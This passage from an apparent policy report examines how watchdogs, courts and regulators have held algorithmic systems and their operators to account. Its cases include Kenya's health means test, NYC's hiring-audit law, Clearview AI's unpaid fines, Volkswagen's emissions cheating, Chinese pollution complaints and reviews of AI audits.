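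Kenyan judges have been willing to rule against the government over technology. In a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a group that promotes the constitution, the High Court of Kenya (2021) quashed the roll-out of a digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The win may not have lasted, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* calls it temporary. In November 2026 the same court declared a 2% technology fee in the health scheme unconstitutional because the public had not had a proper say, but gave the government 120 days to fix the problem (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026)).

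In both cases officials had skipped a step that the law required. An inaccurate formula is harder to challenge in court, because no Kenyan law sets a maximum error for a means test. Litigants also lacked evidence. The High Court of Kenya decided *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025) five months before the authority released its formula, so nobody in that case could show the judges that the formula overcharged the poor. The petitioners did call the means test discriminatory, but they argued that it was unfair to salaried workers, whose contributions depend on their full gross pay.

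### Did weaker institutions mean fewer wins?

| System | How outsiders got the evidence | Who stopped it, and when | Remedy for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents' files, internal documents, Ombudsman | Council of State ended automatic full repayment, two years after the Ombudsman's report | At least €30,000 each |
| SyRI | Court case, without the model | District court, just under two years after the lawsuit began | None |
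| Rotterdam | Information requests | The city, after audits, about four years after launch | None known |
| Sweden | Data from a state inspectorate | The agency, reportedly during an official inquiry, about seven years after the first criticism | None known |
| Robodebt | Debt letters and lawsuits | The government, on conceding a court case, about three years after the first protests | Refunds and compensation |
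| Telangana | Information requests, affected families | Nobody, though the Supreme Court ordered new checks | Some food cards restored |
| Serbia | Legal aid clients | Nobody by December 2023 | None known |
| Buenos Aires | Information requests, records obtained by a judge | City courts, three years after launch | None from that case |
| Kenya | Information request, Ombudsman's order, public survey | Nobody known | None known |

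All five systems in the Netherlands, Sweden and Australia were stopped or lost their most harmful feature, compared with one of the four elsewhere. In a random sample, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 21 times, but these are famous cases, and in rich countries cases often become famous because a court or an inquiry has already condemned the system. Kenya's system has also had much less time to reach an outcome than Robodebt.

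The worst gap in the evidence concerns investigations that never started. Lighthouse Reports' long list of requests gives some idea of how many there are. Most of the requests went to European governments with functioning courts, and nearly all failed to produce a model that anyone could test. Failed requests leave even less trace in countries where officials simply ignore them. In CIVICUS's survey, 45% of responding groups named secrecy about when and how institutions use AI as an obstacle to holding them to account. Many watchdogs do not know what to ask for because, according to Adams and colleagues, fewer than one in five governments are required to disclose their own systems.

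Stronger states did not always have better information laws. Kenya's Ombudsman obtained a formula from a reluctant agency in about three months, whereas disclosure took nearly two years in Rotterdam and Sweden's agency refused. Watchdogs in weaker states exposed harm nearly as well as those in stronger states, but they were less successful at getting systems halted or victims compensated. India's Supreme Court is powerful, but it left the rechecking to the officials who had cancelled the cards, and the country had no working data-protection authority at the time. The Serbian court did not rule on a case similar to SyRI.

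The cases differ most clearly in how much governments paid. Only the Dutch and Australian governments paid large sums, after years of litigation and official inquiries with access to internal papers. But wealth and working courts did not guarantee payment, since the people investigated in Rotterdam apparently got nothing.

Strong states can also give people few ways to challenge a government algorithm. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) examines North Carolina's rules for its own AI, drawing on 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of the state's AI council. North Carolina tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but its rules create no enforceable right, so someone who never received a notice would have no claim under them.

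### Evaluators in Africa

Officials increasingly buy or adapt AI models made abroad, and testing these takes more than a records request. To find out who in Africa can do it, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve evaluation projects from late 2022 to 2025. They asked about four things:

- *Power* has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs.
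- *Access* covers the terms on which others provide these resources, such as how long they last and who can withdraw them.
- *Adequacy* is whether the test is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the place where people will use the system.
- *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely and repeat the work without anyone's permission.

The projects fell into three patterns, depending on who held the two kinds of power.

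| Pattern | Who holds power | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design | 4 | None or minimal where assessed |
| Dependent innovation | Africans design the test but do not control the infrastructure | 5 | Partial, or limited to written criticism |
| Constrained independence | Africans design the test and control all or part of the infrastructure | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

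As an example of the first pattern, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. The study credited ten African clinicians and researchers as co-authors for collecting images, but none had a role in the design or analysis. AfroBench, which tests language models in 64 African languages, is an example of the second. African researchers designed it but ran it on temporary free credits from two providers. Only Sunbird AI in Uganda, which studied speech recognition, and a South African team, which studied sentiment analysis of text, reached high independence.

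In the cases Adan and colleagues studied, designing a test without controlling the infrastructure needed to run it never gave more than partial independence. They concede that this is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But the cases also show that good design never made up for relying on someone else's infrastructure. They worked from public documents and call the result a pattern rather than a statistical finding.

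One of their coding choices makes African control look stronger than it is. They treat a grant as belonging to the evaluator because the funder cannot take it back during the project, so Sunbird's grant from the American Hewlett Foundation counts as African control. That is reasonable for a single study, but less so for a watchdog that has to test each new version of a model, especially after the recent cuts in foreign aid. None of the twelve projects combined dedicated computers, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate.

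The obstacle was sometimes a lack of expertise rather than computing power. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on advanced chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and the Barcelona study ran on a single consumer graphics card. The African hospitals lacked the specialists and institutions to lead such work, which more hardware would not have supplied. A Nigerian respondent similarly told CIVICUS that the country had too few experts able to audit a company's system, so campaigners could not "credibly challenge powerful deployers".

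Governments do not solve this problem by working together. Kenya's state AI safety institute took part in two international testing exercises in 2025. In the second, it wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but the lead institutes from Singapore and Britain ran the models. The automated scoring was among the least reliable for Kiswahili, the language Kenya had contributed. There is no record of Canada running models in these exercises either, so national poverty cannot be the whole explanation. It is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

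None of the twelve projects examined a government's own decisions about its citizens. The reporters in Nairobi could test the government's health formula without special hardware or a foreign company's permission, because it is simple enough to run on a laptop. They controlled the test's design, data and publication. But only the Social Health Authority has the real weights and the registration records, and without those nobody outside the agency can work out which families it overcharged or how much it owes them.

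## What happens when no regulator acts on a finding?

Watchdogs often produce good evidence and then wait for an authority to use it. The wait can be long even in a rich city with a written rule, as New York City's law on hiring software shows. Academics, campaigners and a state auditor all checked whether employers were obeying the law, but the agency responsible for enforcing it did very little.

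### Local Law 144

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York employers to publish annual independent audits of the automated tools they use for hiring and promotion, and to tell applicants about the tools. For each sex, race and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its published audit shows a very low one, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

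For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. In the final count, 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit.

About 95% of these employers published no audit, but outsiders cannot know how many of them were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one of them be covered, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such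 a tool, might think its tool is exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this problem, because the researchers could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. When they wrote to the companies, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The published audits also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the warning level in the 1978 hiring guidelines. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to post a bad audit because it could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for not posting it is at most $547,500 a year by the researchers' calculation.

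A year later, little more had been published. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

### What the state auditor found

An inspector who could question recruiters and see how they used the scores could have determined which employers the law covered. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints instead. It received very few, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

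In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working hotline would probably have received few complaints, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

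The department had also reviewed the audits that 32 companies had made public and found only one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. One company could account for several of these.

The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Watchdogs are supposed to complement a regulator in this way, by identifying companies to check. But every company on the list had published something, so these were the employers most likely to be trying to comply. The department did not check the much larger number that had published nothing, although only it could have found out why.

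The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. Lack of resources cannot be the whole explanation, because the city's technology office was available to help and the department rarely asked. It was also unclear whether the department could investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* describes the law as not giving it that authority, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the law did. After the audit, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

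The outlook has improved since the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, as commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies that the department now has more money, more staff and a research and analytics division, and advises them to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's strategy as enforcing existing laws. The research and the audit may have made it easier to argue for enforcement, but voters and the mayor provided the staff and money.

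### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

New York's enforcement agency made little effort to enforce the rules. Several regulators did act on what journalists and campaigners had found about Clearview AI, but the company ignored the regulators.

Clearview copies photographs of faces from the web and sells access to a tool for searching them, mostly to police. According to PPC Land, the New York Times investigation that made the company famous was published on 18 January 2020. Clearview had about three billion images at the time. Twitter, Google and Facebook demanded that it stop copying photographs from their sites, but the publicity did little harm to the business, because police forces had less reason than a shop to worry about how the people they searched for would react. Clearview now says it has more than 60 billion images.

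In May 2021 the Austrian nonprofit noyb, Privacy International and other groups complained about Clearview AI to the data protection authorities of France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom (Fortune, 2021). Most of the complaints succeeded. France, Greece and Italy fined the company, and the Netherlands added the largest fine, €30.5 million, in September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The fines from these four countries total nearly €100 million, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

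Clearview did not contest most of the decisions and has not paid the fines, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*. A European authority can usually collect a fine by seizing money or property, but Clearview has no presence in the EU, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. So the regulators had staff and legal powers and knew the facts, but could not enforce their decisions against the company.

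The British case is the one Clearview chose to fight. The UK's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces, and a higher tribunal sent the case back in 2025. The Court of Appeal began hearing Clearview's challenge on 19 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports the company's argument that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour. British law applies to some foreign companies only if they monitor behaviour. Clearview also said that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International told the court that working for foreign police does not exempt a company, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

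In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers because, it said, the company "simply ignores" the fines and bans. Austrian law makes some data protection violations crimes, and a manager who travels to Europe is easier to penalise than a company with no money there. But only a prosecutor can bring the charge, so noyb again had to persuade a public authority to act.

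| Where | Decision | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| France, Greece, Italy, Netherlands | Fines of nearly €100 million | Not paid, according to noyb |
| Austria | Authority found Clearview's operations illegal | noyb filed a criminal complaint in 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine in 2022 | Still in dispute in October 2026 |
| Illinois state court | Limits on sales, agreed in 2022 | Binding on Clearview |
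| US federal courts | Class settlement approved in 2025 | Appeals court threw it out in July 2026 |

### Lawsuits in place of a regulator

The limits on Clearview's sales came from a private lawsuit. In private enforcement, people affected by a practice, or groups acting for them, sue the lawbreaker themselves. Illinois relies on this method, rather than an agency, to enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get consent before they collect someone's faceprint or fingerprint. People can sue for $1,000 if a company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or broke the law on purpose, plus their lawyers' fees. The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that they do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

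The ACLU and several community groups sued Clearview under this law in 2020 and settled two years later. Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database, and to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. It could still sell to police elsewhere. This partial victory was more effective than the fines because Clearview is an American company, and a judge can punish it for contempt if it breaks the agreement.

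Winning money was harder. Other plaintiffs brought class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Clearview could not afford to pay millions of people, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company, which was worth about $52 million at the time and would be turned into cash only later. In July 2026, six years after the newspaper story, a federal appeals court cancelled the deal before it had paid anything to the people in Clearview's database. Bilyk (2026), in *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*, reports that the judges thought the lawyers had designed it largely to preserve their own chance of a large payment. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the court objected that nobody representing the nationwide class had signalled agreement to its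 comparatively "meager" benefits.

The same Illinois law worked much better against a rich defendant. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle claims over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. Later that year it switched the software off and said it would delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and it went unused for more than a decade. When the attorney general sued Meta, the state obtained $1.4 billion. Private plaintiffs in Illinois therefore acted years before the Texas attorney general did, although Texas obtained more money.

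European law gives nonprofits a more formal role. Under Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can authorise a nonprofit that works on data protection to complain to an authority for them, to sue the company or to sue the authority. The nonprofit can also claim compensation for them if national law allows it. Each EU country may also let such groups act without authorisation, except to claim compensation. That option is useful for AI because people who do not know that a system harmed them cannot authorise anyone to act. The right to sue the authority is useful because a complainant who hears nothing from a regulator for three months can ask a court to make it deal with the case.

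These rights produce fewer large payments than the Illinois law does. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people must show actual damage, however small, to get compensation for a breach of the GDPR. A group that loses a case in Europe also usually has to pay part of the winner's legal costs. A newer directive allows approved organisations to claim compensation for many consumers at once, and noyb obtained that approval in 2024. A compensation judgment might also be enforceable against a company like Clearview when a fine is not, because American courts are more willing to enforce foreign awards of damages than foreign penalties.

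A court can replace a regulator only under fairly demanding conditions. The law must let someone sue. The evidence must be public, or the judge must be able to order the company to hand it over. The likely award, or a donor, must cover the legal fees. The defendant must also have money or operations within the court's reach. Nearly all of this depends on the legislature and the courts, so private enforcement can make up for a missing or timid agency but not for a state whose courts do not function. Suing is also easier if the victims never signed a contract with the company. American companies often make customers agree to settle disputes in private arbitration, but the people in Clearview's database were not its customers.

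Local Law 144 gives job applicants no right to sue, but some have sued under older discrimination laws. The city's law binds employers, while the older laws can also reach the software companies that most employers rent their tools from. Derek Mobley, who says that more than 100 employers rejected him, sued one of those companies, Workday. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday, which denies discriminating, told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. A judge can order Workday to produce the records of those applications, which are too many for a watchdog to have tested from outside.

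Lawsuits also discourage openness. Fear of being sued is one likely reason New York employers kept bad audits to themselves. A legislature that wants both disclosure and private lawsuits has to make withholding findings riskier than publishing them, which a weak enforcer cannot do.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Car emissions are a cleaner test of what an outside finding achieves, because the same kind of case ended differently in the United States and Europe.

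In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a small research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University about $70,000 to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. The nonprofit expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The university's engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard laboratory test.

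The engineers could prove the discrepancy but not its cause. Their report, published in May 2014, did not name the manufacturers. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions in its explanation to regulators. In December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still polluted far too much.

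The regulators then used a power that no watchdog has. A manufacturer cannot sell a new model year in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency, and the agency and California made clear they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the readings. On 3 September 2015 the company admitted that its software detected when a car was being tested and fully turned on the pollution controls only during tests. According to the agency's notice of violation, it did so only after the threat to withhold approval. The next year Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $10 billion to buy back cars and compensate their American owners.

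In Europe, the evidence was older and the result much worse. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted several times more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limit allowed. European governments had enough expertise to find the problem, but no national authority refused to approve the cars because of it. A manufacturer could choose which country's authority to use, so no authority had much reason to be strict. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban on cheating software.

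The nonprofit study was indispensable because American regulators had been relying on laboratory tests that Volkswagen had learned to pass. But the company answered the study with excuses for 16 months. The regulators' threat to withhold approval worked because every week of delay then cost Volkswagen sales. Most AI companies can release a product without anyone's permission, so they lose nothing when a regulator delays. A regulator that receives a watchdog's finding has to build a case against a product already in use.

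### Public and private complaints in China

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separates the effect of publicity from the effect of information. The experiment covered more than 24,000 of China's largest polluters. Instruments in these plants' chimneys and pipes send readings to the government, and the public can see the readings online.

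The researchers randomly assigned plants to groups, which determined the response whenever a plant exceeded a legal limit. For some plants, volunteers published an appeal to the local environmental regulator on Weibo, a Chinese social network. For others, they complained privately, for example by sending a direct message, using an official hotline or phoning the plant. They made no appeals about plants in the control group.

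The public appeals reduced later violations by about 60%. They also cut emissions of the main air pollutant the researchers tracked by about 12% and of the main water pollutant by about 4%. Private appeals with the same kind of evidence had much smaller effects. The researchers also added likes and reposts to randomly chosen public appeals, and regulators put more effort into those cases. Plants in the control group did not pollute more to make up the difference.

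Regulators could already see the readings, so they learned little from the appeals. They made more effort for popular posts, which suggests that they cared who was watching, perhaps including their own superiors. Some plants may have cleaned up to protect their reputation, but that alone would not explain why likes changed officials' behaviour. As in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, the plants faced an authority that could punish them.

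A call to New York's 311 hotline is private, so nobody notices when it gets lost. The Chinese results suggest that a complainant should publish the complaint and name the agency responsible for dealing with it. That advice applies best where an agency has powers it isn't using and a reason to fear embarrassment. It also requires evidence, which the volunteers got free from a government that had installed the instruments, set the limits and published the readings. Few AI watchdogs start with anything comparable. The Chinese government also might not tolerate a similar campaign on a more sensitive subject than pollution.

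### Which audits led to change

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies of AI audits from 2018 to 2022, as well as audit work by newsrooms, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and public bodies. Only some of the audits led to accountability, which could mean a reformed product, a ban, a fine or a successful lawsuit. Most academic authors did not seem to be aiming for accountability. Only 14% of the summaries of product audits contained the word "accountability", while about a third contained "bias".

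According to the review, successful auditors named a particular company or system, made specific demands, worked with the people affected, and put effort into reaching reporters, campaigners and regulators after taking their measurements. These choices seemed to matter more than technical refinement, the type of auditor, or whether the audit took place before or after release. The Volkswagen case is a partial exception. The engineers did not name the company or make any demands, but they did not need to, because regulators could identify the cars and had a legal limit to enforce.

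Birhane and colleagues found that journalism had the greatest impact. They cite The Markup's investigation of a liver allocation system that favoured rich urban patients and that officials later abandoned. The comparison with universities isn't quite fair, because the review covers hundreds of ordinary academic papers but only two newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, chosen for their prominence. A sample of routine technology reporting would probably show less impact. The review also gives no success rate for any group and counts media coverage as a form of impact, so it is better evidence of what successful audits have in common than of how often audits succeed.

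Many of the strongest examples of non-state oversight depended on a court or another public authority. The ACLU obtained an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to disability support in Idaho. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, brought a legal challenge to an algorithm that sorted visa applicants, and the Home Office stopped using the algorithm.

### When publicity was enough

In other examples in the review, no authority had to act. In 2020 academics reported racist and sexist labels in 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers had used for years to train and test image software, and the university that hosted it withdrew it. Microsoft took down a database of "celebrity" faces, many of them of private people, after a Financial Times investigation. The hiring software company HireVue stopped analysing applicants' faces in video interviews after the Electronic Privacy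 Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC, which is not known to have brought a case. Together with the companies that improved their products after *Gender Shades* named them, Rite Aid's cameras and the rules that Meta deleted, these examples show that watchdogs can sometimes change a company's conduct without any help from the state.

In most of these cases the change was easy to make. A university loses little by withdrawing an old dataset, and a large company can quickly delete a paragraph of rules. But Clearview could not give up its photographs without ending its business, and Volkswagen's engines could not meet the limit without losing performance or needing expensive parts. A company will rarely make a change of that size because of newspaper coverage alone. Some of the easy changes were also incomplete. Copies of Microsoft's database stayed in circulation, and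 researchers went on publishing work based on them.

It is also hard to find a case where publicity worked without any threat of legal action. HireVue and Rite Aid operated in a country where agencies and private lawyers sometimes sue, and their managers may have acted because they expected trouble. If so, the same story would have achieved less against a company that had nothing to fear from its regulator. Even an unenforced law may influence companies. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers in New York avoided automated hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing its rules on them.

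People in weaker states can still benefit from pressure applied elsewhere. When Microsoft improved its face analysis after an American audit, customers in Nairobi got the better version too. This works when a company sells the same product everywhere, but not when it changes its conduct only where somebody is watching. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it still used automated hiring tools, just not for jobs in New York.
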